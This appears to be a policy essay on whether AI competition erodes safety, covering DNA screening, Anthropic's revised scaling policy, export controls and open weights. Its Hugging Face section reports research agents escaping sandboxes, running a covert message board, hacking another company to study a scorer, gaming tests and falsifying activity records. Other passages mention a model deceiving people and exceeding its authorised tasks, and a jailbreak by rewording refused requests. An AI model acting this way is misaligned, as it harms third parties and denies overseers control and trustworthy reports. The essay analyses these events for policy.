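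The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president could change it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. The Senate bill, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require it, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. In mid-November, NTI was still calling for the two to be merged and passed early in the next Congress, so a general legal duty to screen is unlikely before 2027.

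The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The delay therefore isn't due to opposition from the AI companies. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

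Screening has to keep improving as AI does. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But it admits that the usual form of screening is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may have made many current systems inadequate until someone updates them. It is working on better methods, and says it would give screening a lower priority if screening stopped being robust.

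Biosecurity experts quoted in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) welcomed the American policy on synthetic DNA but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to carry it out. One of them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, called screening only one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help in any epidemic, including a natural one. Britain has begun to pay for some of this work. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up vaccine discovery among other tasks, has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

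## Whether competition has lowered safety in practice

The claim that competition lowers safety is about how careful developers are with their own systems. DNA screening and faster vaccines protect people from attackers, but they don't make developers more careful. Every frontier developer has rivals, so nobody can test this claim by studying one without them. The best evidence is the reasons companies gave for changing their safety rules and what they did when caution put them at a disadvantage.

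### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

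On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits the promise to pause. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

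Anthropic, a leading developer, therefore gave up a precaution and named its rivals as a reason, which is close to what the safety claim predicts. But it concedes in the same document that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for pressure it expected, and it denied giving in to the market, according to Fortune (2026).

Competition wasn't the only reason for the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the US government had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers full protection against the most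 capable spy agencies "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would have had the same trouble interpreting the tests and protecting itself from spies.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute attributes less to competition. She thinks Anthropic's safety work always fell short because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms, and that the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right, the new policy changed how Anthropic presents itself more than how it acts.

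The old promise was also weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability levels without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version mainly changes what happens by default.

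| Anthropic's situation | Safeguards under the October 2024 policy | Safeguards under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Stronger ones, or a pause | Stronger ones, or a delay while the lead lasts |
| Close rivals have strong safeguards | Stronger ones, or a pause | At least as good as the rivals', or a delay |
| Close rivals have weak safeguards | It may lower its own | At least today's |
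| It can't tell what rivals are doing | Stronger ones, or a pause | At least today's |

The two versions differ most when Anthropic lacks information about its rivals, which it expects will often be the case. The promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

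Anthropic has promised to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." This makes its caution depend on its lead, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Such leads may be rare, since OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview in under a month.

Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards, but it turned one future commitment, security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, into a recommendation for the whole industry. That weakening also matters for misuse, because anyone who steals a model doesn't have to wait for its capabilities to become widely available. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since an admission would have triggered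 expensive safeguards or a pause.

They worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the centre issued a public statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories included Nobel laureates and the co-founders of two other AI companies, and it drew support from people who want to slow AI as well as people who want to speed it up. The signatories' main charge, quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". Mint's *Anthropic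 is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model helps build the next. The filing is good evidence that the company sees speed as a commercial advantage, but it doesn't show which precautions the company skipped to get it.

### The rest of the industry

Competition has also spread some safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later wrote laws or codes that require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic calls this a race to the top. In its 2026 policy, it promises to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard a rival introduces, if it can do so at a similar cost.

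In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France all failed. The institute campaigns for slower development, and Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add safety controls themselves.

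Companies in the same race moved in opposite directions, so competition alone doesn't determine how careful each one is. The failing grades do fit the prediction that weaker competitors cut more corners, since none of the three companies that received them led the field. Those companies may also have had less money for safety staff.

Testing time would be a more direct measure than promises or grades, but companies publish too little about it for a fair comparison. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to extend the maximum interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had made teams value frequent tests over thorough ones, so the change isn't clear evidence of less testing.

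A bigger problem may be that developers release new models faster than testers can evaluate them. Anthropic says that laboratory trials of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This happened with Active Site's trial of novices. A developer could spend as long as ever on each test and still know less about its newest model.

### When companies held back

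OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model also reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and given it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

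Both decisions cost money, and both companies made them with rivals close behind. The decisions are strong evidence that competition does not force a company to release whatever it has built.

Delayed releases are weaker evidence about the race to develop AI. A company that holds back a release can still use the model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and start on its successor. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Delaying a model's sale by a month or two may hardly affect a company's place in the race.

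A company that pauses training gives up more of its lead. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs in the summer, and a spokeswoman later cited a pause in training as proof that the company takes safety seriously, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The delay followed a serious failure with one of OpenAI's models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

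In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, each in an isolated environment. Most weren't allowed to contact one another or the internet, but some found ways to do both. They turned an internal file-sharing service into a message board, where they swapped discoveries.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't learn how much it mattered. In early July, the agents crashed the service by overloading it. The security team removed exposed passwords, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

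The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the problems discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that were stuck began searching other companies' systems for help. Between 10 and 13 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data.

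OpenAI did not initially know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in a day later.

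For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it would catch them cheating. Early reports said they were after the test's answers, but they had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They also altered records of what they had done. The effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were guarding against.

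Keeping models from criminals would not have prevented the break-in, because nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone and no outsider had access to the main model involved. The damage was small compared with a major cyberattack, but the case shows that a developer can lose control of its agents for days without noticing. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

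### Whether hurry was to blame

Much of what went wrong could have happened at a company with no rivals. OpenAI traces the behaviour to its training methods. The agents had learned to get rewards by cheating, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and adopted goals from one another. This kind of cheating appeared in game-playing programs a decade ago. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do and which protections they would need. The break-in happened during a safety test, so it isn't a simple case of a company skipping testing to save time.

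Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This suggests a common cause, but the companies use similar training methods and are also racing each other, so we can't tell from these incidents which is responsible.

Competition is a more plausible explanation for the slow response. About six weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the return of the message board in July. A company with more time might have stopped its tests until it understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that attempts to get around restrictions had become more common during training, and that training had then reinforced them. It used monitoring tools it had improved after the incident, so it might have missed some of the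 signs earlier. But it admits that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. This insider testimony is relevant, but it concerns the companies' general priorities. OpenAI's published account doesn't show that anyone ignored a warning to keep up with a rival, and large organisations also lose track of warnings when they aren't in a race.

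The agents would probably have misbehaved even without the hurry, but the hurry may well have let the misbehavior go on longer. If so, a slower pace would help more by catching such failures sooner than by preventing them.

### What courts, customers and reputation reward

Developers have commercial reasons to be careful. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI may have protected its sales as well as the public when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

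Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these incentives work much better for some accidents than for others. If a product harms the people who buy it, they can sue or switch to a competitor, so the company faces pressure from both the courts and the market. If an accident harms outsiders, the company's customers have less reason to leave. Hugging Face wasn't using the model that attacked it, and OpenAI's products kept working throughout.

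Outsiders can still go to court, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A large judgment would give every developer a reason to spend more on monitoring.

But the threat of being sued weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose an accident would cost other people $10 trillion and the company responsible is worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when its shares began trading. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $100 billion to the public but saves the company's owners at most $15 billion in expected damages, so they would reject it if it cost $20 billion.

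Reputation has a different weakness because companies share it. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. A careless developer can benefit from the good name of careful ones, and its mistakes could hurt them. Trout also finds that the race for market share pulls research spending away from safety and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

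The market rewards developers much more for preventing failures that customers notice than for preventing a catastrophe. Careful companies also have a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone, because a careless competitor can damage their reputation too.

### Asking to be slowed down

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. It warned that without global coordination, companies would have to decide about safety "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2026, which is sceptical of the idea).

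Employees of the leading companies followed in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. By 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. The letter had about 1,337 signatures by the time Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it.

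Amodei went further in September and called for pacing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. OpenAI representatives said the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If such models would otherwise come six months apart, a 60-day wait would add up to a third to that time and a 90-day wait up to a half. The delay would be shorter if people and older models kept working in the meantime.

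According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks had made the same accusation against Clark a year earlier. Rules that require outside evaluators and long assessments are easier for a rich company to follow than for a new one. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but legislators would decide which developers qualify.

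Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary agreement to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now owns Musk's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) reports that most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

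The suit may fail, but antitrust law poses a real difficulty for companies that want to agree on restraint. In the race models, restraint works best when every company slows down together, and antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from jointly restricting output. A government rule would avoid the problem because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

### An accord without a speed limit

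The government chose something milder. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with the heads or senior executives of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chip maker Nvidia. The document is one page long, and each company that signed agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking other systems unintentionally;
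- an internal team that tests those controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, so companies could meet very different standards and all claim to comply.

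The accord could still help with failures like the one in July. An outside auditor might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring hadn't caught agents exchanging thousands of messages. But the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, which is why Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also didn't sign, so an American company that slowed down voluntarily would have no assurance that its Chinese rivals would do the same.

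### Race pressure or self-interest

Leaders who ask the government to slow them down seem to confirm that they feel trapped in a race. They also had other reasons to speak up. Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for its stock-market listing days before its June statement (Fudan University, 2026). Experts told the Associated Press that the companies wanted public favour before the midterm elections and a chance to set the terms of their own regulation. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also distracts from present harms, such as the military use of AI.

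Another suspicion is that a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, as Futurism argues. That could explain Anthropic's position but not that of all its rivals, since at most one company can be ahead. A company that is behind might want pacing to catch up. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader eventually waits while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. The leading companies might also all benefit if new rules kept out smaller competitors.

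But selfish motives don't show that the race pressure is imaginary. The firms in the models care only about their own profits, yet in many cases they prefer a common limit because each wants protection from the others' haste. A chief executive who says "I would slow down if everyone did" may be both sincere and self-interested. Semafor journalist Reed Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and Clark weren't faking their concern.

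The companies' actions are more informative than their statements. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, the campaign group ControlAI complains that the companies' statements don't bind them to change course, and that OpenAI still plans to build an automated AI researcher. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. If that is true, it is stronger evidence against the company's sincerity than the timing of its share sale. However, Amodei's November plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large concession to make just for good publicity. The plan will be stronger evidence of sincerity if the company keeps supporting that power once legislators put it into a bill.

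## Policies that reduce one danger and increase the other

If a law slowed Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have more time to test their models, but Z.ai might come closer to matching them with a model that anyone can download. Many AI policies involve a similar trade-off, so people who disagree about which danger is greater will often want opposite policies.

### Sharing research and model weights

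Gan's model suggests that if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. But criminals could read the research too. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability came with one month of warning and took four and a half months to spread. If it spread at once, users of a browser that takes three months to fix would be exposed for two months instead of not at all, and a water utility that needs three years would be exposed for 35 months instead of 30.5.

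Publishing a model's weights spreads capabilities more than publishing research does, because someone who reads a research paper still has to train a model. Publishing weights is also irreversible, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

The leading developers could share their findings only with one another. That would remove much of the reward for being first without giving criminals access to them. But a company outside the group would still have a reason to race, and thieves would have more places to steal the findings from.

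Banning American open-weight models wouldn't help much against either danger. An article in Just Security argues that a ban would probably not slow China and would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Attackers can also download the best open-weight model from any country. At the start of December, the best American one trailed the closed models by nearly three months more than the best Chinese one did.

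### Restricting access to new models

Keeping a new model from the public lengthens the availability lag, and defenders can use that time if they have the model. The first drawback is that someone has to choose who gets it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that selective-access programmes favour large, well-known companies. It says many of the defenders OpenAI chose for a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 were already on Anthropic's list.

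If a government chooses who gets new models, it gains power over its opponents as well as over criminals. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how a president could secretly give one party's campaign a new model before an election and refuse it to the other. This is hypothetical, but the US government already influences who gets new models first. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI launched the model more widely after the administration gave its approval in July.

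The second drawback is that restrictions on release widen the gap between the models a company uses and the models everyone else sees. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months before it's ready for release, and a government review adds three more. Outside researchers, journalists and most legislators would then learn what the model can do five months after the company starts using it. If automated research were moving ten times faster than today, those five months would bring more progress than four years at today's pace.

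A release rule also doesn't restrict the company's own use of the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on research models that OpenAI never meant to release. Someone worried about the race would therefore want rules on internal use, and might even prefer earlier release because it gives society more warning.

Letting government testers see a model before its release warns officials but not the rest of society. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a classified threshold for deciding which models the American government previews. RUSI thinks decisions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models. Society would get more warning if companies had to publish what their unreleased models can do, even while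 keeping the models private.

### Controlling exports of chips

Chip controls can slow a rival that needs hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier project, but they can't stop a criminal who needs eight. Some critics doubt that the controls have slowed even rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. They think the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

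If Graylin and Rosenwasser are right, a policy meant to slow a rival state has also helped criminals by shortening the availability lag. But Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their weights, such as attracting customers who don't want to send data to China. The gap might also have closed faster without the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser point to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. This is evidence that the models are cheap and useful, but weaker evidence that they have caught up.

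China's choices make the effect of export controls harder to predict. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its AI companies from buying them, even though they were better than available Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China isn't racing to AGI at any cost. It may also be preparing for a longer contest in which American controls no longer matter.

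### Slowing the leaders

Pacing gives safety researchers more time, but its effect on misuse depends on whether open-weight developers need the leaders' progress. Suppose a capability is forecast one month before the leaders reach it, and open-weight models match it four and a half months after that, so defenders have five and a half months to prepare. Now suppose the leaders pause for three months after the forecast is clear but before the capability appears.

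If open-weight developers keep their old pace, the warning grows to four months and the lag shrinks to one and a half. Defenders still have five and a half months in total, but they can use the new model for only one and a half of those before attackers get an equivalent, which matters if they need the model to find flaws. If the leaders paused for more than four and a half months, open-weight developers would reach the same capability first and defenders would have no early access.

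If open-weight developers depend on the leaders, pacing slows them down too. The lag then stays at four and a half months and defenders have eight and a half months to prepare, so pacing helps against both dangers.

The evidence is mixed on how much Chinese developers depend on American models. Some American officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits would also make sense if its developer had learned from American models that refuse such requests. But Z.ai says it produced GLM-5.3 in about two months by improving a base model it already had. Z.ai could probably have made some progress during an American pause, although its account of its training doesn't show how much it had learned from American models.

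### Protecting weights from theft

Better security for model weights helps reduce both dangers. At a US House hearing covered by Tech Policy Press, one speaker warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release it to the world. Such a theft would eliminate both the developer's lead and the delay before the model's capabilities become widely available.

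Security can still make the race worse if it hides too much. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can't sustain a slower pace if they learn too late that a rival has sped up. A developer should therefore secure its weights but let outsiders check how capable its models are and how fast it is moving. If it hides everything, its rivals may assume the worst, and fewer people could notice if an executive built a hidden loyalty into its systems. Even perfect security wouldn't stop rivals from learning from a model's answers or developing a similar model themselves.

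The table compares these policies with direct work on defences, such as hospital backups and DNA synthesis screening.

| Policy | Danger from the race | Danger from misuse | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing research or weights | Lower, because being first brings less reward | Higher, because capabilities spread sooner | Whether all the leading developers take part |
| Restricting access to new models | Mostly unchanged, but whoever controls access gains power | Lower for some months, if defenders keep access | Who gets access and what developers disclose |
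| Controlling chip exports | A longer lead for one side, which may be good or bad | Little lasting change, or higher if rivals respond by publishing weights | How well rivals manage with fewer chips |
| Slowing the leaders | Lower, if close rivals slow down too | Lower if open-weight developers slow down, otherwise unchanged or higher | How much followers depend on leaders |
| Protecting weights | Lower, if outsiders can still check progress | Lower | How much else the developer keeps secret |
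| Improving defences | Mostly unchanged | Lower | Money, staff and time |

Protecting model weights and improving defences are the policies least likely to reduce one danger while increasing the other. Improving defences also helps against models that are already public, which protecting weights can't do.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of trusted defenders. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent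 it sets*. It couldn't check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

Officials gave reasons for the order that fit both dangers. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That concern is about rival states, but the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a method criminals could also have used. Defending the order, David Sacks said the method gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

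Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government never publicly identified a specific threat that would contradict it.

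Neither fear of criminals nor fear of spies explains the order well. Nationality was the wrong test for criminals, because an American criminal could be just as dangerous, and officials didn't need to cut off a British bank to stop Chinese and Russian spies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and knew the order would do so.

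Export law was also poorly suited to this purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had issued opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The law firm calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the requirement.

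On 26 June, the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but wrongly stops harmless coding requests more often.

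### What defenders and rivals got from it

The order hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders eventually signed an open letter complaining that it had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026). Axios reports that the loss also set back allies' cyber capabilities. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

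Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a seventh of the time it took for the ability to build exploits to become public. Defenders probably lost less than that, because they had used the new versions for only three days and still had other models, such as Opus 4.8. The loss would have been much more serious if they had already built their security work around Fable 5.

Foreign competitors used the order in their advertising. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order. But training a model takes longer than a day, so the order could have changed GLM-5.2's marketing and perhaps its release date, but not the model itself.

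A longer-lasting effect may be that other countries trust American suppliers less. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could turn off access overnight. Customers who want to avoid that risk have a reason to use open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A restriction meant to keep hacking capabilities from spreading could therefore bring more money and users to the developers whose open-weight models spread them.

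The order's effect on the race is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, suggested that people worried about extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American labs were born abroad. Many of them may since have become citizens or permanent residents, so the order would have affected fewer. But a longer ban could have slowed Anthropic considerably by keeping many of its engineers from using its best model.

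Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The order didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos 5 to develop its successor, and it didn't slow any rival. Ball also noted that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China. Those chips would help a Chinese frontier project for years, whereas the order denied China little, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models.

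### Whether open models had made the order pointless

Uren, who thinks progress in open-weight models has made the debate moot, gives the example of a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies. The man had little skill and used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, telling them he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine, and that governments should therefore improve security instead of restricting models.

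The R Street Institute cites tests by Aisle, a company that sells help with fixing software flaws. Eight small, cheap open-weight models all recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave them the relevant code. Finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the work, so the test doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaw on their own.

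The critics are mostly right about Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the method that alarmed the government gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Kimi K2.7. But the critics are wrong about Mythos 5. Anthropic still ranked it above every other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and in July the best open-weight models couldn't build a single full exploit in the joint government test.

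That advantage didn't last, though. GLM-5.3, released in August, was almost as good as the older Mythos Preview at building exploits. Keeping Mythos 5 from attackers after June therefore delayed their access to that level of skill by perhaps two months, and delayed their access to anything only Mythos 5 could do for longer. A two-month delay can be valuable if defenders keep their access, but the June order cut them off too.

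### When people cite misuse but fear something else

Toner suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation cite misuse as a "fig leaf" for their fear of an AI takeover, and she thinks this makes them less credible, though someone can sincerely fear both.

How people should judge a policy also depends on its stated purpose. Suppose a government wants to delay open releases by 18 months. The delay will fail if the aim is to keep terrorists from ever getting a capability, but it could be most of what the government needs if the aim is to prevent accidents during a short and dangerous period of AI development. Critics who hear only about the first aim will reject the policy even though it might serve the second.

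The confusion can also produce bad rules. Someone who fears a takeover should care most about what developers train and how they use it internally. A rule written to stop misuse will usually cover customers instead, as the June order did. Supporters of such a rule might believe they had made a takeover less likely while the most dangerous work continued as before.

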